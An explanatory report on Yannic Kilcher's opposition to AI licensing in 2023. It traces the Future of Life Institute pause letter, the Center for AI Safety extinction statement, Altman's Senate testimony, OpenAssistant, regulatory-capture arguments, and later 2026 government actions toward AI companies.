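# Yannic Kilcher on the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement

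## What did the pause letter and the extinction statement ask for?

The pause letter and the extinction statement are public appeals from 2023 about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the letter in March and asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the statement on 30 May. It is a single sentence that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Between the two appeals, US senators and company executives began to discuss whether the makers of powerful AI should need a government licence.

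Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning research on YouTube, opposed the regulation that the leading AI companies were then requesting. In the same year he co-led OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that built a freely available rival to ChatGPT. His documented objection concerns licensing. The letter, the statement and the licensing idea would have cost the leading companies very different things, so an argument against one of them does not automatically carry over to the others. (The leading companies here are the firms with the strongest models, which in 2023 meant chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.)

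### The pause letter

The institute used GPT-4 as its point of comparison. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had announced the model on 14 March 2023 (Willison, 2023). According to OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asks every AI lab to immediately stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the long and expensive computation in which a model learns from data. The letter calls for the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". If the labs cannot arrange one quickly, it says governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". Under this proposal, companies could keep selling and refining their existing models.

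The labs also had homework for the six months. Together with independent experts they were to write shared safety protocols, under the eye of outside auditors, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile they were to help policymakers speed up AI governance, and here the signatories had a long list:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
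- watermarks to tell synthetic material from real
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

The letter asks for a pause of at least six months and sets no maximum. In a policy brief of 12 April, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said the pause should last until labs had the protocols. It had already conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the wider governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

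Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, quickly pointed out that the letter did not define a model's "power" or explain how anyone would verify a halt. The institute addressed the first gap in its FAQ by proposing training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as the measure. It wrote that most researchers considered this a good proxy for how powerful a model is, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. It gave no number, and could not easily have done so, because OpenAI had not released the figure for GPT-4. The April brief relied instead on Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch, who estimated that GPT-4's training compute was about 700% above that of the next closest model, Google's Minerva. If that was roughly right, very few organisations were near such a threshold, which fits the institute's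 remark that its call addressed "a very small pool of actors".

The signatories presented the dangers as four questions. Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones"? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber, outsmart and replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? The first two were recognisable worries about the chatbots of 2023, while the last two concerned systems that did not yet exist. The signatories linked all four to an "out-of-control race" between labs whose engineers, they said, could not understand or reliably control what they were building. They argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not settle such questions.

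The pause letter also cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories agreed and wrote that "that point is now."

### Who signed, how many, and when

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. The institute says everyone else first learned of the text when asked to sign it.

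Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, is the first signatory listed in a PDF edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, is second. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak made the headlines. Heads of smaller AI companies also signed, such as Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Connor Leahy of the lab Conjecture. Three research scientists at DeepMind signed as well, one of whom co-founded the institute. The PDF's sample of prominent signatories includes no chief executive of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. Anthropic's spokesperson told Kahn only that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented.

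Sources disagree about the letter's date. The Future of Life Institute dates it 22 March 2023 and has counted its anniversaries from that day, but the public saw it about a week later. *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), a post on an online forum, linked to it at 04:04 on 29 March, which would be the evening of 28 March in the United States if the forum's clock runs on universal time. Press coverage followed that morning. An embargo explains at least part of the gap. The institute said that someone had shared the embargoed letter on social media too early, and that pranksters had added false names before it was ready to publish widely.

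The false names probably also explain some of the confusion over numbers. Kahn counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch. Two days later, Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, reported over 30,000, yet the April policy brief has "over 20,000" and the PDF of 5 May has 27,565. The institute's page showed 31,810 in August 2026, so "more than 30,000" is the safe figure. The "over 50,000" that sometimes appears is the count *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence* gives for a different document, the institute's 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence. That count has since passed 134,000.

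### First reactions, and three terms

Some of the sharpest early criticism came from inside the field. The linguist Emily Bender rejected the letter, although the first of the twelve works in its supporting footnote is a paper she wrote with three co-authors on the risks of large language models. She said on Twitter that the harms lay in the concentration of power, discrimination and damage to the information and natural environments, and had never been about "too powerful" AI. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the six-month moratorium "a terrible idea" and saw no realistic way to carry it out without government enforcement, which he thought would be anti-competitive. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. Kahn reported all three criticisms within a day of the letter's launch.

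Narayanan's suspicion is close to what economists call regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they should restrain, often by keeping competitors out. Open models and licensing also recur in the argument. Anyone can download, run and modify an open model's trained weights, which are the numbers the model has learned. Licensing means requiring developers to get government permission to build or release a model above some threshold.

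The pause letter contains no licensing rule and does not mention open models. The Future of Life Institute's later proposals came closer to addressing both. Its April brief made seven recommendations to policymakers, including having accredited auditors certify high-risk systems before release, requiring a risk assessment for access to large amounts of computing power, and preventing and tracking leaks of models. The institute had in mind the recent case of Meta's language model LLaMA, which its newsletter had noted was leaked within days of its release, after which anyone with the technical skill could run it on a computer. By September, the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) explicitly called for licences to deploy powerful systems, though not to build them.

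### The Senate hearing

Licensing first reached Congress by another route, a hearing held by a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who had signed the pause letter. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), begins with the chair, Richard Blumenthal, playing a recording in what sounded like his own voice. He then revealed that software had cloned the voice and ChatGPT had written the words. He described the hearing as the first in a series "intended to write the rules of ...", and said Congress had missed its chance with social media.

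Altman spoke in favour of licences for powerful models. Several senators from both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, liked the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Future of Life Institute had sent the subcommittee a memorandum the day before.

### The extinction statement

Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement. *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a par with other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. It does not explain how AI might kill everyone or how likely that is, and it proposes no law, agency, licence or pause.

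The comparison with nuclear war is also weaker than it sounds, because it concerns only how much attention the risk deserves. Someone who thought extinction improbable but still worth serious effort to prevent could sign in good conscience. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) goes further, describing the risk itself as "on scale with nuclear war".

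The extinction statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about the specific risks or remedies, and that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message" (Roose 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He also described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. On the signature page, the Center adds that people find it difficult to speak about the most severe risks, and that it hoped to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously. Common knowledge requires that people who share a view also know that the others hold it.

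More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the extinction statement by the first day. The list begins with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks. Hinton had left Google that same month, he said, to speak more freely about the technology. The next three names are Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the three leading companies. Senior people at Microsoft also signed, but none of Meta's leaders had, and neither had Yann LeCun, its chief AI researcher and the third winner of that Turing Award. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the pause letter's problem with false names.

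The Center for AI Safety published its views on policy separately from the statement, and signing the statement did not mean endorsing them. A week after the statement, the Center wrote favourably in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* of making developers legally liable for the harms their systems cause and of letting humans override automated decisions. Both ideas came from the AI Now Institute, an organisation better known for its work on present-day harms.

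### What each document would have cost the leading companies

Bengio, Russell, Mostaque and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Andrew Barto signed both documents. Mostaque's company had released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download, so not all makers of open models opposed them.

The heads of the leading companies signed the statement but not the letter. If Altman had signed the letter, he would have publicly promised to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4, and outsiders could have checked whether he did. The statement committed him to nothing specific, and he signed it two weeks after recommending licences to the Senate. Roose mentioned in passing that the March letter had few signatures from the leading labs. The Future of Life Institute believed that the companies wanted a pause and held back only because of competition, but it offered no evidence for this. A year later Aguirre,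 the institute's executive director, conceded in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had not paused.

The suspicion of self-interest therefore applies differently to the two documents. The pause letter's proposed halt at the level of GPT-4 would have restricted OpenAI most, because it was then in the lead, but would also have stopped rivals from overtaking it. The extinction statement placed no restrictions on anyone, so if it helped the leading companies, it did so indirectly, by adding credibility to any rules they later proposed.

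| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI announces GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter |
| 28–29 March | The letter becomes public and press coverage begins |
| 12 April | The Future of Life Institute publishes its policy brief |
| 16 May | Altman, Montgomery and Marcus testify before the Senate subcommittee |
| Week of 22 May | Altman and two OpenAI colleagues propose an international AI body modelled on the nuclear watchdog, the International Atomic Energy Agency |
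| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |

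## What did Kilcher say, and what was he building at the time?

Kilcher has a doctorate in AI from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, but most people in machine learning know him from YouTube. He posted his first video in 2017 and had more than 230,000 subscribers when Jon Krohn interviewed him for the Super Data Science Podcast's *SDS 733* (2023). In a typical video he works through one research paper for half an hour or more. He also presents *ML News*, an irregular round-up of developments in the field.

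His day job is chief technology officer of DeepJudge, a Swiss company that sells search software to law firms. He and his colleagues started it at the end of their doctorates, before ChatGPT existed, after a university project put them in touch with lawyers. When Krohn said that DeepJudge's software probably used open models, Kilcher did not correct him.

His other project in 2023 was OpenAssistant, and it bears most directly on his opposition to licensing.

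### How OpenAssistant worked

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without releasing the model or its training data. Kilcher complained to Krohn that the company had "gone full business" and would not even explain exactly how it had built ChatGPT. He and a group of volunteers set out to replicate it in the open, working with LAION, a non-profit that publishes free datasets for AI research.

A language model trained only on a large body of text can continue a passage well but follows instructions poorly. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good conversations, a step called fine-tuning. OpenAI had published the general method in a paper on its InstructGPT model but kept the example conversations private. Kilcher thought the lack of this data was the main obstacle for open developers.

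So the volunteers wrote their own. One person typed a question into the project's website, several others wrote alternative answers, and others continued the conversation from those answers, so each opening question could grow into a branching tree. Volunteers also rated the messages and ranked competing answers from best to worst. The team could fine-tune a model directly on the conversations. The rankings were for a further step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, then adjust the assistant until that model scores its answers highly.

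*OpenAssistant Conversations*, by Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, reports 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, from more than 13,500 volunteers. Kilcher had advertised "over 600k human-generated data points" in his release announcement, *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!* He was presumably counting both the messages and the ratings, which total 622,735.

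Kilcher told Krohn that he was "mostly the noisemaker", using his channel to bring people in, and that others had done considerably more of the work.

### What he stood to lose

Kilcher announced the release on 15 April 2023, 24 days after the date on the pause letter and within the six months it proposed. The pause would not have stopped him, because OpenAssistant's team fine-tuned models that other people had already trained, and none of the results was more powerful than GPT-4. A pause might even have helped the project catch up with ChatGPT by holding OpenAI back.

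Licensing threatened open models more directly. A company that loses its licence can switch off its model, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a rule that relies on withdrawing licences works poorly for open models. Some of OpenAssistant's models were also built on LLaMA, whose leak the Future of Life Institute had cited as a warning three days before Kilcher's announcement.

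Kilcher therefore had a stake in open models when he attacked OpenAI's proposal. His stake seems to have been more about conviction and reputation than money, since the project gave its dataset away. He wrote in his announcement that the future of AI development depended heavily on public datasets and models. DeepJudge may also have given him a commercial interest, if Krohn was right about its software.

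OpenAssistant started in January, and Kilcher announced in a video on 24 October that it was shutting down (Willison 2023). The team said that other developers were already training on its data, which it counted as success, and that it could no longer justify the work of running the servers and moderating contributions. Kilcher also told Krohn that contributing to open models had become harder for individuals since "giant companies and entire nation-states" had joined in.

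### His record in the spring and summer of 2023

Kilcher's podcast feed, *Yannic Kilcher Videos (Audio Only)*, gives titles, notes and often a timed outline for the videos he also released as audio. These show which topics he chose, but usually not what he said about them.

A few weeks before the pause letter, Kilcher spent just under three minutes of a news episode on OpenAI's plans for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. His notes link to OpenAI's essay on the subject, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, so he knew one of the letter's main pieces of evidence before the letter appeared. The letter quoted the essay's line about independent review back at the company.

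When the letter came out at the end of March, his feed turned to OpenAssistant. He posted about the early models, then the full release, and then explained a paper on giving models longer memories. He also held an "AI Alignment Livestream" that spring, which LAION describes as playing around with OpenAssistant and AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. LAION lists it between the first models and the 15 April release, which suggests that he held it while the letter was still news. He could easily have mentioned a pause there, but no transcript is in circulation.

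The *ML News* episode of early May came closer to the argument about extinction. According to his outline, Kilcher spent more than five minutes on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. His notes link to a post by Dan Hendrycks, who soon organised the extinction statement, and to two by Yann LeCun, who did not sign it. He then spent four and a half minutes on a leaked memo in which a Google employee argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage that would keep open models from catching up. Later in the episode he discussed Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, on safety and competition. He was evidently following both sides of the dispute, but the outline doesn't show which he found more persuasive.

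His clearest statement came around the Senate hearing of 16 May. Sam Altman had proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Kilcher posted that asking for regulation was "a classic move of market leaders to suppress all competition", and he called OpenAI petty. The wording comes from a copy on an aggregator site, not his own account, so the exact date and what he was replying to are uncertain. He also made a video about the hearing titled "OpenAI suggests AI licenses".

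Kilcher's post is about motive. He objects that the leading firm was asking for a rule that would burden its competitors, an argument that depends on who was asking. He does not say that AI is safe or that a licence could never be useful.

Kilcher followed the hearing video with explanations of two technical papers. When the extinction statement appeared on 30 May, he did not devote an episode to it. In June he went through a paper claiming that GPT-4 had solved a set of MIT exercises with 100% accuracy, and showed his audience the duplicated questions and unsolvable problems that other people had found in it. He was therefore willing to challenge exaggerated claims about AI's abilities.

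He was just as impatient with claims about what it might do wrong. That summer a New Zealand supermarket's recipe bot made the news for suggesting a mixture that would produce chlorine gas. Kilcher wrote his own recipe program and made a video about the episode, which he called "a prime example of intellectual dishonesty of journalists and AI critics".

### The podcast interview

Kilcher explained his views most fully in his Super Data Science Podcast interview, which Krohn released on 21 November 2023. They may well have recorded it some weeks earlier, because Kilcher says in it that OpenAssistant is still collecting data, but he had announced the project's closure before the interview came out.

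Krohn asked how much of a problem alignment would be as systems grew more powerful. Kilcher replied that it depended on what the word meant. He was "a big fan" of alignment in the sense of an assistant that understands what you want and does the right amount of work without elaborate instructions. He said he did not know how to engage with the question of whether an AI would share our ethics or refrain from destroying us, because such conversations went into "super philosophy mode almost instantly". He conceded that a model that respects human rights was probably better than one that does not.

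This is the closest he comes to addressing the extinction statement. He declines to discuss extinction, but he does not call it impossible or give any reason to think it unlikely. His position is weaker than that of LeCun, who openly disagreed with Hinton and Bengio.

Krohn described two camps, one that wants dangerous models kept proprietary so that someone can decide who uses them, and one that wants them open so that as many people as possible can look for the risks. Kilcher sided with the second, which he said had been right in almost every case in history. He thought keeping models proprietary would simply let their owners control everyone else. He also said that every big regulation was "completely drafted and lobbied by the big proprietary providers" of whatever was being regulated. He gave no example, and the claim is surely too strong to hold for every big regulation.

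Kilcher thought two groups gained from "banging the doom drum". The first was companies like OpenAI, which in his view wanted as much regulation as possible so that nobody could catch up with them. The second was people who won attention with extreme opinions, including "all the doomers" and habitual critics of language models. He summarized their reasoning as "I point out flaws in LLMs, I get clicks, I get money." He concluded that the audience should adjust for these incentives.

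The second charge fits Kilcher too. He also earns money from an audience with firm opinions about AI, so a listener who took his advice would have to discount him along with the doomers. He was gentler about motives when he liked the result. He told Krohn that Meta's free release of its Llama models was a strategy that drove down the prices OpenAI and Google could charge and might draw developers to Meta's own platforms, but he still called it "really cool". So he judged Meta's self-interest by its effects, and he could have judged OpenAI's the same way, by asking whether the licences it wanted would have done any good.

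Kilcher conceded more about the technology's reliability than his tone would suggest. When a listener asked how to make models robust to unexpected consequences, he answered, "you really can't". He said developers can add systems that detect some failures and can train away a fault once they can name it, but they have to address faults one at a time. The pause letter's signatories had similarly complained that nobody could reliably control these systems. Kilcher was thinking of products like ChatGPT, where a user who gets a bad answer can click a button for another, and he thought that was fine, but the signatories were worried about later systems whose mistakes might be harder to undo.

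Asked where AI was heading, Kilcher said he had "absolutely no idea". He said some people expected to reach human-level intelligence by predicting text better and better, and granted that a perfect predictor would come pretty close. He himself hoped for progress in robotics, where getting a mechanical gripper to pick something up was still a huge challenge.

### What can be inferred about the letter and the statement

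There is no known direct comment by Kilcher on either document. His podcast feed for March to June 2023 has no episode devoted to the letter or the statement. That is weak evidence of silence, because the feed leaves out some of his videos, including the alignment livestream, and he could have mentioned either document in a news episode. Everything quoted here dates from 2023, and his views may have changed since.

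We can therefore only infer his view of the two documents from what he said about licensing, and the inference is stronger for the extinction statement. The heads of the leading companies signed it, so someone who believed that OpenAI was warning of doom to keep competitors out would very likely have seen it as part of the same tactic.

Kilcher's view of the pause letter is less clear. His distrust of regulation probably extended to the rules the letter called for. But the market leaders had not asked for the letter, so his complaint about the Senate proposal would need further argument to apply to it, and no source shows him making that argument.

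There is almost nothing from which to infer whether Kilcher thought a pause could have worked. The closest remark is his forecast in the Super Data Science Podcast interview that developers would keep making models bigger "until it is no longer physically possible, and then some more". He was answering a question about model design, not about whether governments or rival labs could agree to stop, and he went on to compare AI with computer chips, whose makers keep passing limits that people had called final.

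## Did these calls serve the leading AI companies?

In his post about OpenAI, Kilcher claims that licensing would hold back the company's competitors and that OpenAI asked for it for that reason. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, because a company can sincerely want a rule that happens to suit it.

### How a rule can help a company it restricts

The argument about effect starts from fixed costs. To get a licence, a developer has to run safety tests, pay auditors and employ people to deal with the regulator, and much of this costs about the same whatever the developer's size. Suppose, for illustration, that the total is $5 million. That would add 5% to the costs of a company spending $100 million to train a model, but it would be a hundred times the budget of a group adapting someone else's model for $50,000.

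If the rule drives such groups out, the leading company may gain more from their absence than it pays to comply. Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in May 2023, warned the senators of "so much burden that only the big players can do it", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

Even with enough money, an open project would still need somebody to hold the licence and take responsibility for the model. LAION could perhaps have applied on behalf of OpenAssistant's volunteers, but it could not have taken responsibility for what strangers did with modified copies.

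Legislators can burden open developers without any help from the leading companies, though. In *AI #12*, published the week of the hearing, the blogger thezvi quoted a hostile summary of the European Parliament's draft AI law. According to the summary, the law would make open-source developers and GitHub, where many of them publish their code, liable for unlicensed models that became available in Europe. But the same draft would also have hurt OpenAI and Google by stopping them from selling other developers access to their models.

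Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made a much fuller case than Kilcher did. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards for developing the most powerful models, with licensing as one way to enforce them. Howard noted that many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, but his argument does not depend on that.

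Howard compares a powerful model to a computer or a pen, because each has so many uses that nobody can guarantee it won't be used for harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service, such as ChatGPT's text box. People inside the company can still study the full model, retrain it and use it to build the next one, so their advantage grows. Outsiders who want the same power will steal a copy, bribe someone, or spend about $100 million, by Howard's estimate, to train their own. Licensing widens the gap, he argues, because a newcomer needs permission to build anything as good as the best existing model, and the board that grants permission becomes an obvious target for regulatory capture.

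All of this would be true even if every executive were sincere. Howard's argument also doesn't depend on AI being harmless, since his worry about concentrated power gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful.

However, Howard's claim that models are very easy to copy and steal weakens his argument that the law should regulate uses. He says that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But if models are that easy to steal, training a dangerous one does create a danger, because a thief could take it before the developer released it and would ignore rules about use.

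### The licence Altman asked for

Altman's proposal of 16 May 2023 fits the argument best. Gorrell quotes its three parts in *Sam Altman Suggests AI Licensing Regime In Senate AI Hearing*: an agency that could grant and revoke licences, specific safety tests that models would have to pass before release, and independent audits by experts to check compliance.

Altman had anticipated the objection. He told the senators that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and he warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on where to draw the line, Altman said the easiest way was a threshold of training compute, which might have to come down as developers found more efficient methods. He would have preferred to define dangerous capabilities, and offhand he named two: helping to create new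 biological agents, and persuading or manipulating people.

A high threshold would have spared OpenAssistant. Altman still wanted small developers to follow some rules, but lighter ones. That is a reasonable answer to Kilcher's complaint as things stood in 2023.

But the exemption would have lasted only while open models stayed well behind. Licensing would have begun roughly when an open model became good enough to take OpenAI's customers, which was also roughly when a model might help somebody design a pathogen. A cynical executive and a worried regulator could both have chosen that threshold, so it is weak evidence of Altman's motives. His other example, a threshold for influencing people's beliefs, was much less generous to small developers because, read literally, it could have covered ordinary chatbots.

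Several people defended Altman that week, or at least asked critics to leave his motives alone. They were answering a common charge, not Kilcher in particular. Eli Dourado, whom thezvi quotes, doubted that Altman was being selfish but still thought he was wrong, and wanted to debate the merits. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that our view of dominant firms seeking regulation should depend much on how sincere their chief executives seem.

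They were right about the merits. Whether licensing would prevent a catastrophe doesn't depend on whether OpenAI would profit or Altman was sincere. But motive still matters to legislators who rely on companies to explain what their models can do and which tests are feasible. They need a second opinion from someone who doesn't gain from the answer.

The evidence about Altman's motives is ambiguous. According to the blogger thezvi, he had neither a salary nor equity in OpenAI, which counts against simple greed but not against ambition or loyalty to the company. Senator Richard Durbin said it was unusual for a corporation to ask for regulation. Thezvi replied with two precedents, neither of them reassuring: Facebook and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

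The most candid reply came from the same blog post. Senator Josh Hawley had said at the hearing that agencies usually get captured by the interests they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. The blogger agreed about capture but was "fine with it" in this case because AI might kill everyone. Without that risk, he said, he would oppose regulation too. The real disagreement is probably about how likely catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it fairly likely will accept a less competitive market to prevent it, while someone who thinks it remote will see only the harm to competition.

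### The extinction statement

The extinction statement could help the leading companies only indirectly. Readers would have to take the fear seriously, legislators would have to respond with licensing rather than, say, liability, and the licences would have to hurt rivals more than leaders. Howard makes the first of these connections himself when he writes that warnings of extinction had led many people to propose standards for model development and ways to enforce them.

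The timing doesn't fit this very well. Altman asked for licences two weeks before the statement appeared, and he avoided the subject of extinction in doing so. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that he might have meant jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world".

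If he was using warnings of doom to win support for licences, this was a strange moment to hold back. thezvi thought he had strategically chosen not to say that everyone might die. Perhaps he judged that the senators would find it absurd. In that case he was still choosing his words for effect, but to sound moderate.

The charge of self-interest does not fit Hinton, who had left Google, or Bengio, an academic. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei may still have signed out of self-interest, but the other two signatures show that people could hold the view without a leading company to protect. A reader who discounts the three executives entirely still has to answer Hinton and Bengio.

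### The pause letter and its signatories

The argument that these calls served the leading companies fits the pause letter worst. A licence lets the leader carry on at some cost, but the letter asked the leader to stop for six months. Rivals could have used that time to catch up, though not to overtake.

Altman's testimony complicates this. When Hawley asked him about the letter, he said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. If that was true, the pause would have had little effect on his company, and it could have delayed Google, which thezvi reported was training its Gemini model. A company trying to suppress competition would have had reason to support the pause, but Altman said the letter had the wrong frame. He wanted standards that a model must pass, and asked what anyone would do when the six months ran out. He may have feared that the pause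 would be extended, or that rivals would cheat. A cynic could also say that licences suited him better because they would have let OpenAI keep training.

Some signatories had commercial interests of their own. Mostaque ran an AI company when he signed, and Musk later ran one that competed with OpenAI. Companies that are behind gain when the leader stops, so one can suspect these signatories of self-interest too, but it would be the opposite of the kind Kilcher complained about.

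We know more about the motives of lesser-known signatories, thanks to a paper written for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people, ranging from retired academics to company chief executives. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect an apocalypse. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. The interviewees signed because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted to alert developers, regulators and the public.

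Several of them shared the critics' worry about concentrated power. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, said a very few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest nation states. He also hoped the letter would give companies cover to be cautious, which assumes competition was pushing them to go faster than they wanted.

This is weak evidence, as Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge. Only about a quarter of the people they approached contributed, the interviewees approved how the paper presented them, and anyone who had signed to hurt a competitor would have been unlikely to admit it. Still, if most early signatories did not expect a pause, it is hard to believe they signed as part of a plan to freeze the market.

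The interviews also show that people with nothing to sell can favour rules that would suit a leading company. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, thought the largest models did not need to be publicly accessible. Vardi and two others raised the possibility of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. Rules like these would have restricted open models at least as much as Altman's licence, and probably more. So a critic who worries about the effects of such rules has reason to oppose them even if their supporters meant well.

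### Altman's testimony in 2025

On 8 May 2025, with Donald Trump now president, Altman testified to the Senate again, before the Commerce Committee. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy the European Union with a "heavy-handed" process of prior government approval, and Altman used the word "disastrous" in reply. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarised this more broadly, as Altman saying that requirements to vet AI systems before release would be "disastrous". Soon afterwards Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, and that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of it going too far.

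It was still a reversal. The first item on his list in 2023 was a licence that an agency could refuse, which is a form of prior approval.

The reversal fits neither account of Altman's motives well. If he had wanted licences to keep competitors out, he had more reason to want them in 2025, when he told the senators that American models were not far ahead of Chinese ones. He also had more reason if he had wanted them because powerful models were dangerous, since the models had become more powerful. He may have learned something about regulation, as he said. thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* includes a less flattering guess, that he was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. That guess explains both hearings quite well. In 2023 senators from both parties were keen on an agency, so agreeing with them earned goodwill with little immediate downside, and in 2025 the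 committee's chair wanted to hear about beating China.

None of this tells us what a licence would have done to small developers, because Congress had not created one.

### Licensing without a licensing law

The closest thing to a test came in 2026, when the government restricted a leading company. A presidential order on AI said it did not authorise mandatory licensing, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to extra safeguards,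 according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). In early August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) also calls the result de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare.

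The immediate effect was the reverse of what the capture argument predicts. Anthropic lost its best products for weeks while, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, comparable models remained available elsewhere. The episode also didn't look like a company getting the regulator it had asked for. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complained that the decision followed no formal testing or agreed threshold, and that it was hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to crush a company it disliked. An executive who had hoped in 2023 to profit from licensing might have reconsidered after seeing how easily a government could use that power against a leading company.

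In the longer run the system could still favour large companies. The administration did not publish the framework, and Conner notes that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had seen it. Anthropic had the staff and standing to negotiate its way back within three weeks, but a volunteer project would have struggled to do so. In September, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that Altman had confirmed the government's review of OpenAI's new model, Astra. He said the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it." Companies that take part in such reviews learn what the government wants, which others have to guess. This advantage is only plausible so far, since no source here documents the framework keeping a small developer out of the market.

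### The antitrust suit

In September 2026, four paying subscribers sued the companies behind Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini over a different kind of cooperation, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. On 12 September, Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis had publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers allege that this amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

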